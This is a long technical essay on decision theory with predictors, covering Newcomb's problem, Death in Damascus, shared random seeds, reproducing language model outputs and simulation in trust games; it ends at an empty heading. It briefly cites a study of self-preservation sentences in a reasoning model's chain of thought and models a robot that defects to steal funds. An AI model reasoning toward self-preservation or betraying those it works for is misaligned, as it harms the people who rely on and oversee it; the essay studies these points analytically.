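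Evidential decision theory also recommends buying, but Levinstein and Soares reject the theory because of cases like this one. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An accurate and honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that he sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. Paying is then excellent evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because the owner's decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

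Levinstein and Soares allow that another version of causal decision theory might buy the coin, so they add a case that does not depend on coins. Survival is now worth $1,000, and the man may also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 if Death is there and −$1 if not. Wherever Death is, the man would do better in either city than on Olympus. Standard causal decision theory therefore never recommends the climb, and a man who follows it dies in one of the cities with nothing. Functional decision theory recommends Olympus, where the man also meets Death but gets $500. A private coin toss between the two cities would also be worth $500.

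One difficulty for functional decision theory is saying when a prediction depends on the man's procedure. In an earlier version of the paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) state that Death runs a copy or near copy of it. The later version treats this as only one possibility. Death might instead look up the man's location in an appointment book, and Levinstein and Soares say that if the book is reliable, its contents still depend on the man's procedure. But they also imagine a Newcomb predictor who goes only by eye color, in a world where 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. They say that this prediction does not depend on a blue-eyed agent's procedure, so the agent should take both boxes.

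Both predictors can be equally reliable, so a good record does not show which kind the man is facing. Suppose Death's book is based on some inborn trait that the man doesn't know about. The man's procedure then has no bearing on where Death goes, and if he is undecided he should value each city at 5 and refuse the toss, as causal decision theory recommends. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there is no full theory of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output, or of how similar two procedures must be to be treated as one. They think the answers are clear in their own examples. That seems right if Death runs a copy of the man's procedure, but less so if he only consults a book.

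### If the man has a coin of his own

Lu points out that the man could flip the penny he was going to pay with. If Death cannot foresee that flip either, it is worth 5, and paying 1 for the merchant's toss wastes money on all three theories. Ahmed's second premise is then false, so the argument works only if no other unpredictable coin is available.

The theories still differ when the coin is free. If Death can foresee unaided picks, evidential and functional decision theory value the flip at 5 and each city at 0, so they require the man to flip. Causal decision theory also values the flip at 5, but it values each city at 5 too when the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either one, and otherwise it prefers one of the cities. On Joyce's view, the man may therefore either flip the coin, which saves him half the time, or pick a city, which always kills him.

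Harper avoids this result by assuming that Death cannot predict the outcome of any chance device, including one inside the man's head. An undecided man then survives half the time even if he doesn't buy the coin, so refusing it is worth 5 and buying it is worth 4.

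## Sharing the random seed with the predictor

Harper's assumption that Death cannot predict any chance device fails for a computer program if Death can copy its random number generator. A predictor with that much access can proceed as follows:

1. Pause the agent just before it chooses, and copy its program, its input and the current state of its generator.
2. Run the copy until it chooses an action.
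3. Set the payoffs according to that action.
4. Let the real agent choose, starting from the state it was in at step 1.

The state of a generator is whatever it needs to compute its next number. For the toy generator, the state is the last number it produced. After two draws from a seed of 7, the state is 1, so the copy and the real agent will both draw 8 next. The predictor could also use the original seed if it knew how many numbers the agent had drawn since.

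Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use a similar arrangement in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a library of test problems in which the test program can run copies of the agent it is testing. The tests make sense only for agents that the paper calls semi-deterministic, meaning that two copies with the same training act identically within one run of the program. Such an agent can still be random from one run to the next, for example by reading its random numbers from a fixed list that the program generates afresh for each run. Each copy has to keep its own place in the list, because otherwise a simulated copy would use up the number meant for the real agent.

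### Why some pure policy is always optimal

Under a shared seed the copy and the real agent always do the same thing, so the prediction is always right. In the notation used for the separate draw, a and d are the payoffs when the predictor correctly expects the first and the second action, and b and c are the payoffs when the predictor is wrong. An agent that takes the first action with probability p now expects

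pa + (1 − p)d.

The payoffs from wrong predictions no longer appear, so the expected payoff is a weighted average of a and d, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The same holds for any number of actions, so the agent can do no better than always take the action with the highest payoff when correctly predicted. A mixture does equally well only if every action in it ties for that highest payoff.

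In the usual versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. Bell and colleagues observe that such a problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on the situation and the action but not on the policy. Every Markov decision process of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

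The value of private randomness to an agent with a given p is the separate-draw payoff minus the shared-seed payoff, which equals p(1 − p)(b + c − a − d). In Newcomb's problem this value is zero because the payoff is additive. In Death in Damascus it is 20p(1 − p), the man's entire payoff, so under a shared seed he earns 0 whatever he does. In the coordination game, where both players want to match, it is −3p(1 − p). For example, the policy with p = 1/3 earns 2/3 with separate draws and 4/3 when the opponent shares its seed.

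### Asymmetric Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem has the same optimal policy under both rules, and in Death in Damascus a shared seed makes all policies equally bad. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, a version by Bell and colleagues, sharing the seed changes the optimal policy from a mixture to a single action. Escaping is still worth 10 and being caught in Damascus is still worth 0, but being caught in Aleppo is worth 5.

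Let p be the probability of going to Aleppo. With a separate draw, Death is in Aleppo with probability p, so going there is worth 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, and staying in Damascus is worth 10p. The expected payoff is

p(10 − 5p) + (1 − p)10p = 20p − 15p²,

which peaks at p = 2/3. With a shared seed Death always catches the man, so the expected payoff is just 5p.

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Separate draw | Shared seed |
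|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 1/2 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

If Death knows the seed, the man should always go to Aleppo, where being caught is less bad. This earns 5 under either rule. The mixture that was best with separate draws earns half as much when Death knows the seed.

A source of randomness that Death cannot copy is worth about 1.67 to the man, the difference between the two best payoffs. It is worth 5 in the original version and nothing in Newcomb's problem.

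Always going to Aleppo is not ratifiable, because with Death certain to be there, going to Damascus would be worth 10. The mixture with p = 2/3 looks better on this test. If the man holds fixed only the probability that Death is in Aleppo, he values each city at 6.67 and has no reason to change. But under a shared seed he actually gets half that, because Death is always in the city he chooses.

### Adversaries that see the coin flips

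Computer scientists face the same question when they study online algorithms, which must respond to events one at a time without knowing what comes next. They imagine an adversary who knows the algorithm's code and chooses the events, and judge the algorithm by the ratio of its loss to the lowest loss possible in hindsight. They classify adversaries by how much they see of the algorithm's coin flips. An oblivious adversary sees no flips and chooses every event in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each event after seeing the algorithm's responses to earlier ones, and so sees the effects of past flips. The strongest adversary sees all the flips, including future ones.

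A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $2, and she doesn't know how long the season will last. If she buys on the first day and the season ends that evening, she has spent twice what she needed to. If she rents on the first day and buys on the second, at worst she spends $3 when $2 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.5. No other pure policy has a lower worst-case ratio. But if she buys on the first day with probability 1/3 and on the second with probability 2/3, her average cost is $1.33 for a one-day season and $2.67 for a longer one. Since the lowest possible costs are $1 and $2, an oblivious adversary can't push the ratio above 1.33.

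An adversary who sees her coin ends the season on the day she buys. She then spends $2.67 on average where $1.67 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.6, so she would have done better not to randomize. Shai Ben-David, Allan Borodin, Richard Karp and others proved in 1990 that if a randomized algorithm guarantees some ratio against an adaptive adversary whose own costs are counted in hindsight, a deterministic algorithm can guarantee the same ratio. Randomization therefore gives no advantage against an adversary who sees every flip.

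A predictor who shares the agent's seed corresponds to the strongest adversary, and one who knows only the agent's probabilities corresponds to the oblivious one. Watching past flips makes no difference in a problem with a single choice, because the predictor must act before the only flip that matters. An adversary wants the algorithm to do badly, whereas Newcomb's predictor is willing to pay out a million, but the weighted average above holds for both.

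### The adversarial offer

Some offers are good for an agent with private randomness and bad for everyone else. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss one that they take from earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline and pay nothing. A predictor has already simulated the agent. If the simulated agent took box 1, the predictor put $3 in box 2, and if it took box 2, the predictor put $3 in box 1. If it declined, the predictor put $3 in a box chosen at random. (In a harsher version the predictor also leaves both boxes empty for an agent that appears to randomize.)

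With separate draws, the best policy is to take each box half the time. The agent then finds the $3 in half of all games, so it receives $1.50 on average and gains $0.50 after paying $1 for the box. With a shared seed, the agent always takes the same box as the copy, finds it empty and loses $1, so the best policy is to decline.

Evidential decision theory recommends declining, because an agent that learns it is taking a box should expect to lose $1. Functional decision theory also recommends declining, because both instances get their choice from the same calculation. Causal decision theory recommends taking a box, because the agent can't change what is in the boxes, and at least one of them has an expected value of $1.50 or more for an agent that doesn't know where the $3 is.

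By the same reasoning, causal decision theory recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, until Neal and Aaronson pointed out that the person choosing might be the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea extends.

### A causal reasoner who may be the copy

Cooper and colleagues first extend the argument to a predictor who is right only 75 percent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent should think it is that she is the simulation. On one view, she should give heads and tails equal weight and split the weight on tails equally between her two instances, which makes the probability 1/4. On another, she should treat the one instance under heads and the two under tails as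 equally likely, which makes it 1/3. One-boxing gains $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second, so a causal reasoner can choose to one-box without settling the dispute.

They then prove more generally that a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs about where she might be can always endorse the optimal policy if two conditions hold. The prediction must depend smoothly on her probabilities, and she and anything that depends on her policy must randomize independently. The adversarial offer with shared randomness shows that the result can fail without independence.

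Suppose the reasoner expects to decline, as the optimal policy requires. If she is the copy, her choice determines where the $3 goes, but the real agent will decline anyway, so her choice doesn't affect the payoff. If she is the real agent, the copy has declined, the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, and taking one gains her $0.50 on average. She therefore prefers to take a box if she assigns any positive probability to being the real agent.

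Other expectations don't help. Suppose she expects to take box 1 with probability 0.6, take box 2 with probability 0.2, and decline with probability 0.2. She then prefers to take box 2 whether she is the real agent or the copy. If she is the real agent, box 2 holds the $3 with probability 0.7, so taking it gains $1.10 on average. If she is the copy, taking box 2 puts the $3 in box 1, where the real agent will probably look and will find $1.80 on average, compared with $1.20 if the copy declines.

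In general, she prefers the box she thinks she is less likely to take. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the copy has no preference and the real agent still expects to gain $0.50 from either box. Joyce's method of gradually adjusting her expectations would take her to this tie. She would then pay $1 for a box she valued at $1.50 and always find it empty.

The argument assumes that the reasoner learns nothing about the other instance's choice from the fact that she is choosing, and that she evaluates her own action with the other instance's action held fixed. Causal decision theorists will accept the second assumption, but it requires her to consider a case that can't happen. Taking a box looks attractive because the copy might have declined, and with a shared seed the copy never declines when the real agent takes a box.

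In Newcomb's problem the same assumption does no harm, because the effects of the two instances' choices add up. In the adversarial offer they don't. When both instances are declining, nothing changes if only the copy switches, and the agent gains $0.50 if only the real agent switches. Adding these effects suggests a gain of $0.50 if both switch, but the result is a loss of $1.

With separate draws, the sum is still a good guide to the effect of small changes in policy. If the agent starts taking a box 1 percent of the time, the real agent and the copy both take a box in only 0.01 percent of games, so the outcome when both do has little effect on the average result. With a shared seed, they always take a box together, so both do in 1 percent of games.

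### When the copy is slightly off

The predictor's copy of the agent may be inexact. Suppose the copy one-boxes with probability 0.60 and the real agent with probability 0.55, perhaps because they received slightly different inputs. Each compares the same random number between 0 and 1 with its own probability, and one-boxes if the number is lower. They disagree only when the number falls between 0.55 and 0.60, which happens 5 percent of the time. If each drew its own number, they would disagree 49 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.49).

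The copy one-boxes 5 percentage points more often than the real agent, so their choices must differ at least 5 percent of the time, however they are linked. With the shared seed, the copy one-boxes and the real agent takes both boxes in every mismatch. That is the best outcome in Newcomb's problem, but the agent still averages $600,450, the same as with separate draws, because the payoff is additive. If the figures are instead the probabilities of staying in Damascus, the man survives 5 percent of the time and earns 0.5 on average, compared with 4.9 with separate draws.

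With more than two actions, the method of drawing an action also matters. Suppose a program lays its options end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the one where the random number lands. If the copy's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, and the agent's are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the two distributions differ only by 5 percentage points moved from A to C. But both boundaries of B are in different places, so the copy and the agent disagree 10 percent of the time.

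Sharing can also fail altogether on some occasions. Say that the man and his copy draw the same random numbers with probability m and independent ones otherwise. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus his expected payoff is then

5mp + (1 − m)(20p − 15p²).

The best p is (4 − 3m)/(6(1 − m)), which rises from 2/3 with no sharing to 5/6 when m is 1/2 and 1 when m is 2/3. From there up, the man should always go to Aleppo, even though up to a third of Death's simulations use different random numbers from his. In the adversarial offer, choosing a box at random gains $0.50 on average with separate draws and loses $1 with shared ones, so declining is better once m exceeds 1/3. The same calculations apply to an agent who thinks that the predictor has the seed with probability m.

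### Reproducing a language model's choice

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most software that serves language models draws a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a copy with the same seed picks the same token as the real model if their scores are identical. If the scores differ slightly, they still pick the same token unless the top two totals are nearly tied.

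The scores often differ slightly because computers round numbers. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab traces most of the variation in language models' answers to this effect. A server handles many requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Given the same set of requests, the server would produce identical scores. To reproduce one answer on an ordinary server, a predictor would therefore have to reproduce the load from other users too.

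*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes only the sampling, so the token probabilities can still vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures this variation, which can reveal a drift in a token's probability, such as from 0.60 to 0.55, even when the text is the same.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how well a shared seed works despite the rounding. They wanted to check whether a company that sells access to a model really runs the model it advertises. A verifier recomputes each token with the same seed and compares it with the company's token. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidate tokens. Even when the company's version of the model was slightly altered, often more than 95 percent matched.

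But the verifier recomputes each token from the text the company's model has already written, so one mismatch does not affect the next token. A predictor's copy lacks this advantage because it has to write the whole text before the real model starts. If each token independently had a 98 percent chance of matching, the copy would reproduce a 100-token answer 13 percent of the time and a 300-token answer about 0.2 percent of the time.

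Different texts can still end in the same choice, and they nearly always will if the model nearly always one-boxes. But if the model sometimes one-boxes and sometimes two-boxes, differences in the text can change its choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect a model's accuracy. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same set of questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling.

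Suppose, as a worst case, that the two choices become independent as soon as the texts diverge. Then m is the chance that the copy reproduces the whole text. For a 100-token answer, m is 0.13. The best policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus is then to go to Aleppo with probability 0.69, only slightly higher than with separate draws. Always going to Aleppo is best only for answers of about 20 tokens or fewer.

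The copy and the agent can also end up using different random numbers despite sharing a seed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that changing the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is fixed. Suppose the toy generator starts from a seed of 7. The copy bases its choice on the second number, which is 1, and one-boxes. The real agent has used an extra number for something else, so it bases its choice on the third number, which is 8, and two-boxes. Successive numbers from a good generator are effectively unrelated, so a shift of one place makes the copy's draw no more informative about the agent's than a separate draw would be.

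A difference in the prompt is potentially worse, because the agent can respond to it. If the prompt reveals which instance is the copy, an agent could one-box as the copy and two-box in reality, collecting $1,001,000 every time. A shared seed wouldn't help the predictor, because the two instances would be responding to different prompts.

Software can remove the numerical variation, but it slows the model down. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. When the lab used arithmetic that doesn't depend on the number of requests, the model gave only one answer, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Software from LMSYS later reduced this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found a larger slowdown on a busy server, where one request that needed a reproducible answer forced the whole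 batch onto the slower arithmetic and cut the server's output by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve reproducible serving for debugging and verification.

*LLM-42* proposes generating text with a fast method, checking it against the reproducible calculation, and rolling back wherever the two disagree. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists this among several recent schemes for language models and reports no known equivalent that has been evaluated for image-generation models.

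A predictor who accesses the agent through a commercial service can't choose the software that runs it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a code that helps them notice changes to its system, but warns that identical requests may still get slightly different answers.

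## Predicting action probabilities

A predictor who cannot get an agent's seed may still be able to learn its action probabilities. The best policy then depends on how the predictor uses them. In Newcomb's problem, let F(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box for an agent that one-boxes with probability p. F is a response function, because it gives the predictor's response to each policy. A predictor who knows only p has no information about how the agent's draw will come out, so the expected payoff is

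1,000,000F(p) + 1,000(1 − p).

Raising p gives up some of the $1,000 but may make the box more likely to be full. Raising it is worthwhile wherever the slope of F is greater than 0.001. Under Aaronson's rule, F(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the best p is 1. If F levels off before p reaches 1, the agent can sometimes take both boxes at almost no cost.

The response function can also allow for errors. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). This is a straight line from 1 − α at p = 0 to α at p = 1. With the standard amounts of money, the agent should always one-box if the line's slope, 2α − 1, is greater than 0.001, and always two-box if it is less. The slope equals 0.001 when α is 0.5005, which is the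 threshold Neal derived for agents that do not randomize.

### Cutoff rules

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent's probability p of taking only that box is greater than 1/2. An agent with p = 0.51 always finds the box full and also takes the clear box 49 percent of the time, so it earns $1,000,490 on average. With p = 0.501, it earns $1,000,499. Average earnings approach $1,000,500 as p falls toward 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and the agent averages $500. Any policy with p above 1/2 does worse than one with p slightly closer to 1/2, so there is no optimal policy.

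Bell and colleagues point out that an optimal policy always exists if the payoffs change continuously with the policy, but may not exist if they jump. The lack of an optimal policy matters little in this case, since an agent with p = 0.500001 earns within a tenth of a cent of the limit. If the predictor also filled the box at exactly 1/2, flipping a fair coin would be optimal.

The forum post *Cheating Omega* uses this rule to argue that plain one-boxing is a mistake. Its author plans to flip two quantum coins and take both boxes only if both land tails. The author then has a 75 percent chance of one-boxing, so the predictor should expect one-boxing, and the author earns $1,000,250 on average. The $250 advantage over always one-boxing remains if the predictor reverses 1 percent of his predictions at random, because the box is equally likely to be full under either policy.

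The post is right that a predictor who wants to maximize his accuracy should use this cutoff. If he fills the box with probability f, he is right with probability pf + (1 − p)(1 − f), which is highest at f = 1 whenever p is above 1/2. But if p = 0.51, he pays out the million every time and is right only 51 percent of the time.

A predictor who cares more about discouraging two-boxing can raise the cutoff. One commenter proposed leaving the box empty unless p is exactly 1, but lowered the cutoff to 99.95 percent after another objected that nobody can be certain of one-boxing, since they might die first. An agent facing that cutoff can gain at most 50 cents by mixing. With a cutoff of 0.99, it can gain at most $10, by choosing p = 0.99 if the predictor fills the box at that value. Raising the cutoff makes the predictor less accurate, because an agent with p = 0.98 finds the box empty even though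 it one-boxes 98 percent of the time.

### A majority of several samples

A simulating predictor has to estimate p from samples. Suppose he runs three copies with separate draws and goes with the majority. All three copies one-box with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p), so

F(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The slope of F is 6p(1 − p). Setting it equal to 0.001 gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The larger solution, p ≈ 0.99983, is the best policy, and under it the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games. On average, it gains about 17 cents per game from the clear box and loses about 8 cents because the opaque box is occasionally empty, which leaves it about 8 cents ahead of an agent that always one-boxes.

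Mixing never raised the agent's expected winnings with only one copy. With three copies, the agent loses the million only if at least two of them two-box. If the agent two-boxes with a small probability e, this happens with probability about 3e², for an expected loss of about $3,000,000e². This is less than the expected $1,000e gained from the clear box if e is below about 1/3,000.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that always two-boxes (p = 0) would lose money by one-boxing once in 6,000 games, because two copies would almost never one-box together. Always two-boxing is therefore better than any policy close to it, even though always one-boxing pays a thousand times as much.

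More copies make mixing more profitable:

| Copies in the majority vote | Best p | Gain over always one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |
| Exact cutoff at 1/2 | None (just above 0.5) | Approaches $500 |

The majority vote approaches the cutoff rule as the number of copies, n, grows, because the share of copies that one-box tends toward p. This share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Once that difference is much smaller than the distance between p and 1/2, the majority almost always matches the more likely action.

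Policies very close to 1/2 remain risky even with many copies. The agent with p = 0.51 earned $1,000,490 against an exact cutoff. Against a predictor that goes by the majority of 101 copies, it finds the box full only 58 percent of the time and earns about $580,000. With 10,001 copies it earns about $978,000, still less than it would earn by always one-boxing.

The response is a smooth curve no matter how many copies vote, so an optimal policy exists. Bell and colleagues focus on continuous problems partly because a predictor can always fall back on sampling.

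### Estimating a language model's probabilities

A predictor can sometimes read p directly. If a language model has to answer immediately with one of two words, it computes a probability for each, and these give p. If the model reasons first, there are too many possible texts to add up all their probabilities. Even with two plausible options at each of 300 tokens, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ texts.

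The token probabilities at the end of one text show only how likely the model is to one-box after that reasoning. Suppose 60 percent of its texts argue for one-boxing and end with a 99 percent chance of choosing it, while the others argue for two-boxing and end with a 2 percent chance of one-boxing. Then p is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.602, but a predictor who reads the probabilities from one text will see either 0.99 or 0.02. Averaging these numbers over many texts gives p, but the typical error is only about 3 percent smaller than when counting the answers.

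*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) estimates a reasoning model's answer probabilities by stopping the model partway through its reasoning, generating many continuations from that point, and counting the answers. It keeps the temperature and other sampling settings fixed throughout. A predictor would likewise need to use the settings the real agent will use, since changing the temperature can change the action probabilities.

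*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to interpret a reasoning model. It regenerates the reasoning from different points to see which sentences affect the outcome, and finds that sentences about self-preservation have little effect on the model's final decision. A predictor who read only one chain of reasoning and found a forceful argument for two-boxing in it could easily overestimate the argument's effect on p.

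### What a predictor can do with samples

Cooper and colleagues ask which response functions a predictor can produce by running a fixed number of copies of the agent and acting on what they do. Their causal reasoner one-boxes because she thinks she may be one of these copies, so their argument works only if the prediction comes from copies she could be.

For two actions, they prove that F must be a polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, unless F is always 0 or always 1. Any such polynomial works. The majority-of-three rule qualifies, for example, but F(p) = 4p(1 − p) does not, because it equals 1 at p = 1/2. Under this function, an agent with p = 0 never gets the million, so the predictor must leave the box empty when every copy two-boxes. An agent that flips a fair coin must always get the million, but its copies will sometimes all two-box too, so the predictor cannot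 guarantee it a full box.

Mathematicians study a closely related problem called the "Bernoulli factory", which is to produce an event with probability f(p) by flipping a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2022) gives the example f(p) = p² − p³. Three flips are enough, since the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability p²(1 − p).

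More functions become possible if the number of flips can depend on earlier results. Mossel and Peres's *New coins from old* shows that a machine with fixed memory can then produce exactly the ratios of polynomials with rational coefficients. A machine with a simple kind of unlimited memory can also produce some others, such as the square root of p. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor could run copies of the agent in pairs until a pair agreed, then predict that choice. The box would be full with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), and the best policy would be to two-box about once in 2,000 games, which would gain an average of about 25 cents per game over always one-boxing.

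A predictor limited to a fixed number of copies can approximate any continuous response. He runs the copies, notes what share of them one-box, and responds as if p were that share. If three out of four one-box, he fills the box with probability F(0.75). Cooper and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the largest error over all policies shrinks to zero and the optimal policies approach those of the original problem. The largest error does not shrink to zero for a cutoff or any other response with a jump, because the approximation stays badly wrong for some policies near the jump however many copies the predictor runs.

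### When the causal argument endorses too much

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which mixing is optimal. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does.

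Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if she ran three copies of Dorothea each time, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Defecting always adds 2 to Dorothea's payoff, and Theodora's cooperation adds 3. If F is Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion, Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F².

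Always cooperating and always defecting both earn about 2.08, while the optimal policy, with p ≈ 0.88, earns about 2.19. If Dorothea thinks she may be the original or any of the six copies that Theodora runs, causal decision theory can endorse the optimal policy. But it can also endorse always defecting, or the worst policy, p ≈ 0.36, which earns about 1.68.

### The poisoned wine

When the predictor's response jumps as the agent's action probabilities change, causal decision theory may not even endorse the optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which the predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any positive probability that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The optimal policy is never to drink, because an agent that drinks with positive probability p always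 has poisoned wine and averages −100p.

Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe, so drinking it would gain her 1. If she is something in the predictor's mind, her action makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. She therefore prefers to drink if she assigns any positive probability to being the real agent. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem arises under every reasonable theory of where she might be.

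The difficulty disappears if the predictor uses a sample. Suppose he runs one copy of the agent with a separate random draw and poisons the wine if the copy drinks. The agent's expected payoff is p(1 − 101p), so the best policy is to drink with probability 1/202. A causal reasoner who is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent can endorse this policy. If she is the real agent, she expects to gain 1 − 101p by drinking. If she is the copy, drinking lowers the real agent's expected payoff by 101p, because the real agent drinks with probability p and would then get −100 instead of 1. At p = 1/202 the gain and the loss are both 1/2, so she has no reason to change her policy.

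With n copies, any one of which can trigger the poisoning, her best probability of drinking is about 1/(202n), which approaches zero as n grows. She can endorse the optimal policy for any finite number of copies, but not when the predictor responds directly to that probability.

Causal decision theory evaluates one action at a time. When the predictor samples the actions of copies of the agent, changing one copy's action slightly changes the prediction, and these effects add up across the copies to the slope of the response function. Where the response function jumps, it has no slope, and no single action changes the prediction. Cooper and colleagues also considered letting the agent imagine that the predictor treats her chosen action as her whole policy, but found that this can conflict with the optimal policy even when the response function is smooth.

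### Predictors with interests of their own

So far the problem has specified the predictor's rule, but a predictor who has something to gain will choose his own response. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the man can exploit a Death who always goes to the more likely city. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability just above 1/2, Death waits there, and the man's expected payoff is close to 7.5. A Death who wanted to minimize the man's expected payoff would go to Aleppo only if this probability were above 2/3. The man's expected payoff would then be at most 6.67, which he would get by going to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

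Kovařík and colleagues study a predictor who can gain from cooperating with the agent. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he will use to make a profit of $40,000. If she lends it, his robot either cooperates and splits the profit or defects and steals her money. She can also walk out. In a second version she may trust Bob partially, by using a safer but less profitable arrangement. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the outcomes are:

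| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust (second version only) | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, it will defect whenever she trusts it, so she walks out. Suppose she can pay $2,000 to simulate it first. As in rock-paper-scissors, she may learn either the robot's exact action or only its probabilities, which Kovařík and colleagues call pure-strategy and mixed-strategy simulation. Alice then makes the best choice for herself given what she has learned, breaking ties in Bob's favor.

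### If Alice sees the exact action

Seeing the action makes some cooperation possible, but not complete cooperation. If Bob's robot always cooperated, Alice would stop paying to check it, and Bob would then be tempted to send one that defected. The game has an equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) in which Bob's robot defects 2 percent of the time and Alice checks it by simulation 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it without checking. When Alice doesn't check, she loses $100,000 in 2 percent of games, an average of $2,000, which is exactly what checking costs. Bob gets $20,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, since he steals $100,000 in the 20 percent of games in which she doesn't check. Alice earns $17,600 on average. In another equilibrium, the robot always defects and Alice walks out.

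Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, prove that seeing the exact action lets both sides gain in a broad class of trust games. They also find that making simulation cheaper usually does not make Alice use it more often, because how often she simulates depends on Bob's temptation to defect, which stays the same. In the game above, she would still simulate the robot 80 percent of the time if simulation cost $1,000, but the robot would defect only 1 percent of the time.

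### If Alice sees only the probabilities

Suppose the robot cooperates with probability r, and Alice can learn r but not what the robot will do this time. Trusting it earns her 20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100 on average, so she should trust it if r is at least 100/120, or about 83 percent. Bob does best by staying close to the cutoff, like the agent with p = 0.51 in Newcomb's problem. A robot that always cooperates earns him $20,000, while one that cooperates 83 percent of the time earns him about $33,300 on average.

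Alice gains nothing on average by trusting such a robot, and she has paid $2,000 to simulate it. Bob could cover this cost by raising r to 85 percent, but he has no reason to, because once Alice has paid, she will trust any robot above 83 percent. Alice foresees this and doesn't simulate, which leaves her to trust blindly or walk out. If she trusted blindly, Bob would send a robot that always defected, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

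The collapse depends on Alice choosing what is best for her after seeing r. If she could commit to simulating every robot and rejecting any with r below 0.99, Bob would send one with r = 0.99 and she would earn $16,800. But if Bob sent a robot with r = 0.9 anyway, she would have to turn down an expected $8,000 to keep her commitment.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the negative result to any game in which the robot sees Alice's move before it acts. Bob can make the robot treat her just well enough after the move he wants that she chooses it, and as harshly as possible after any other move. She gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so simulation isn't worth paying for.

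### Partial trust

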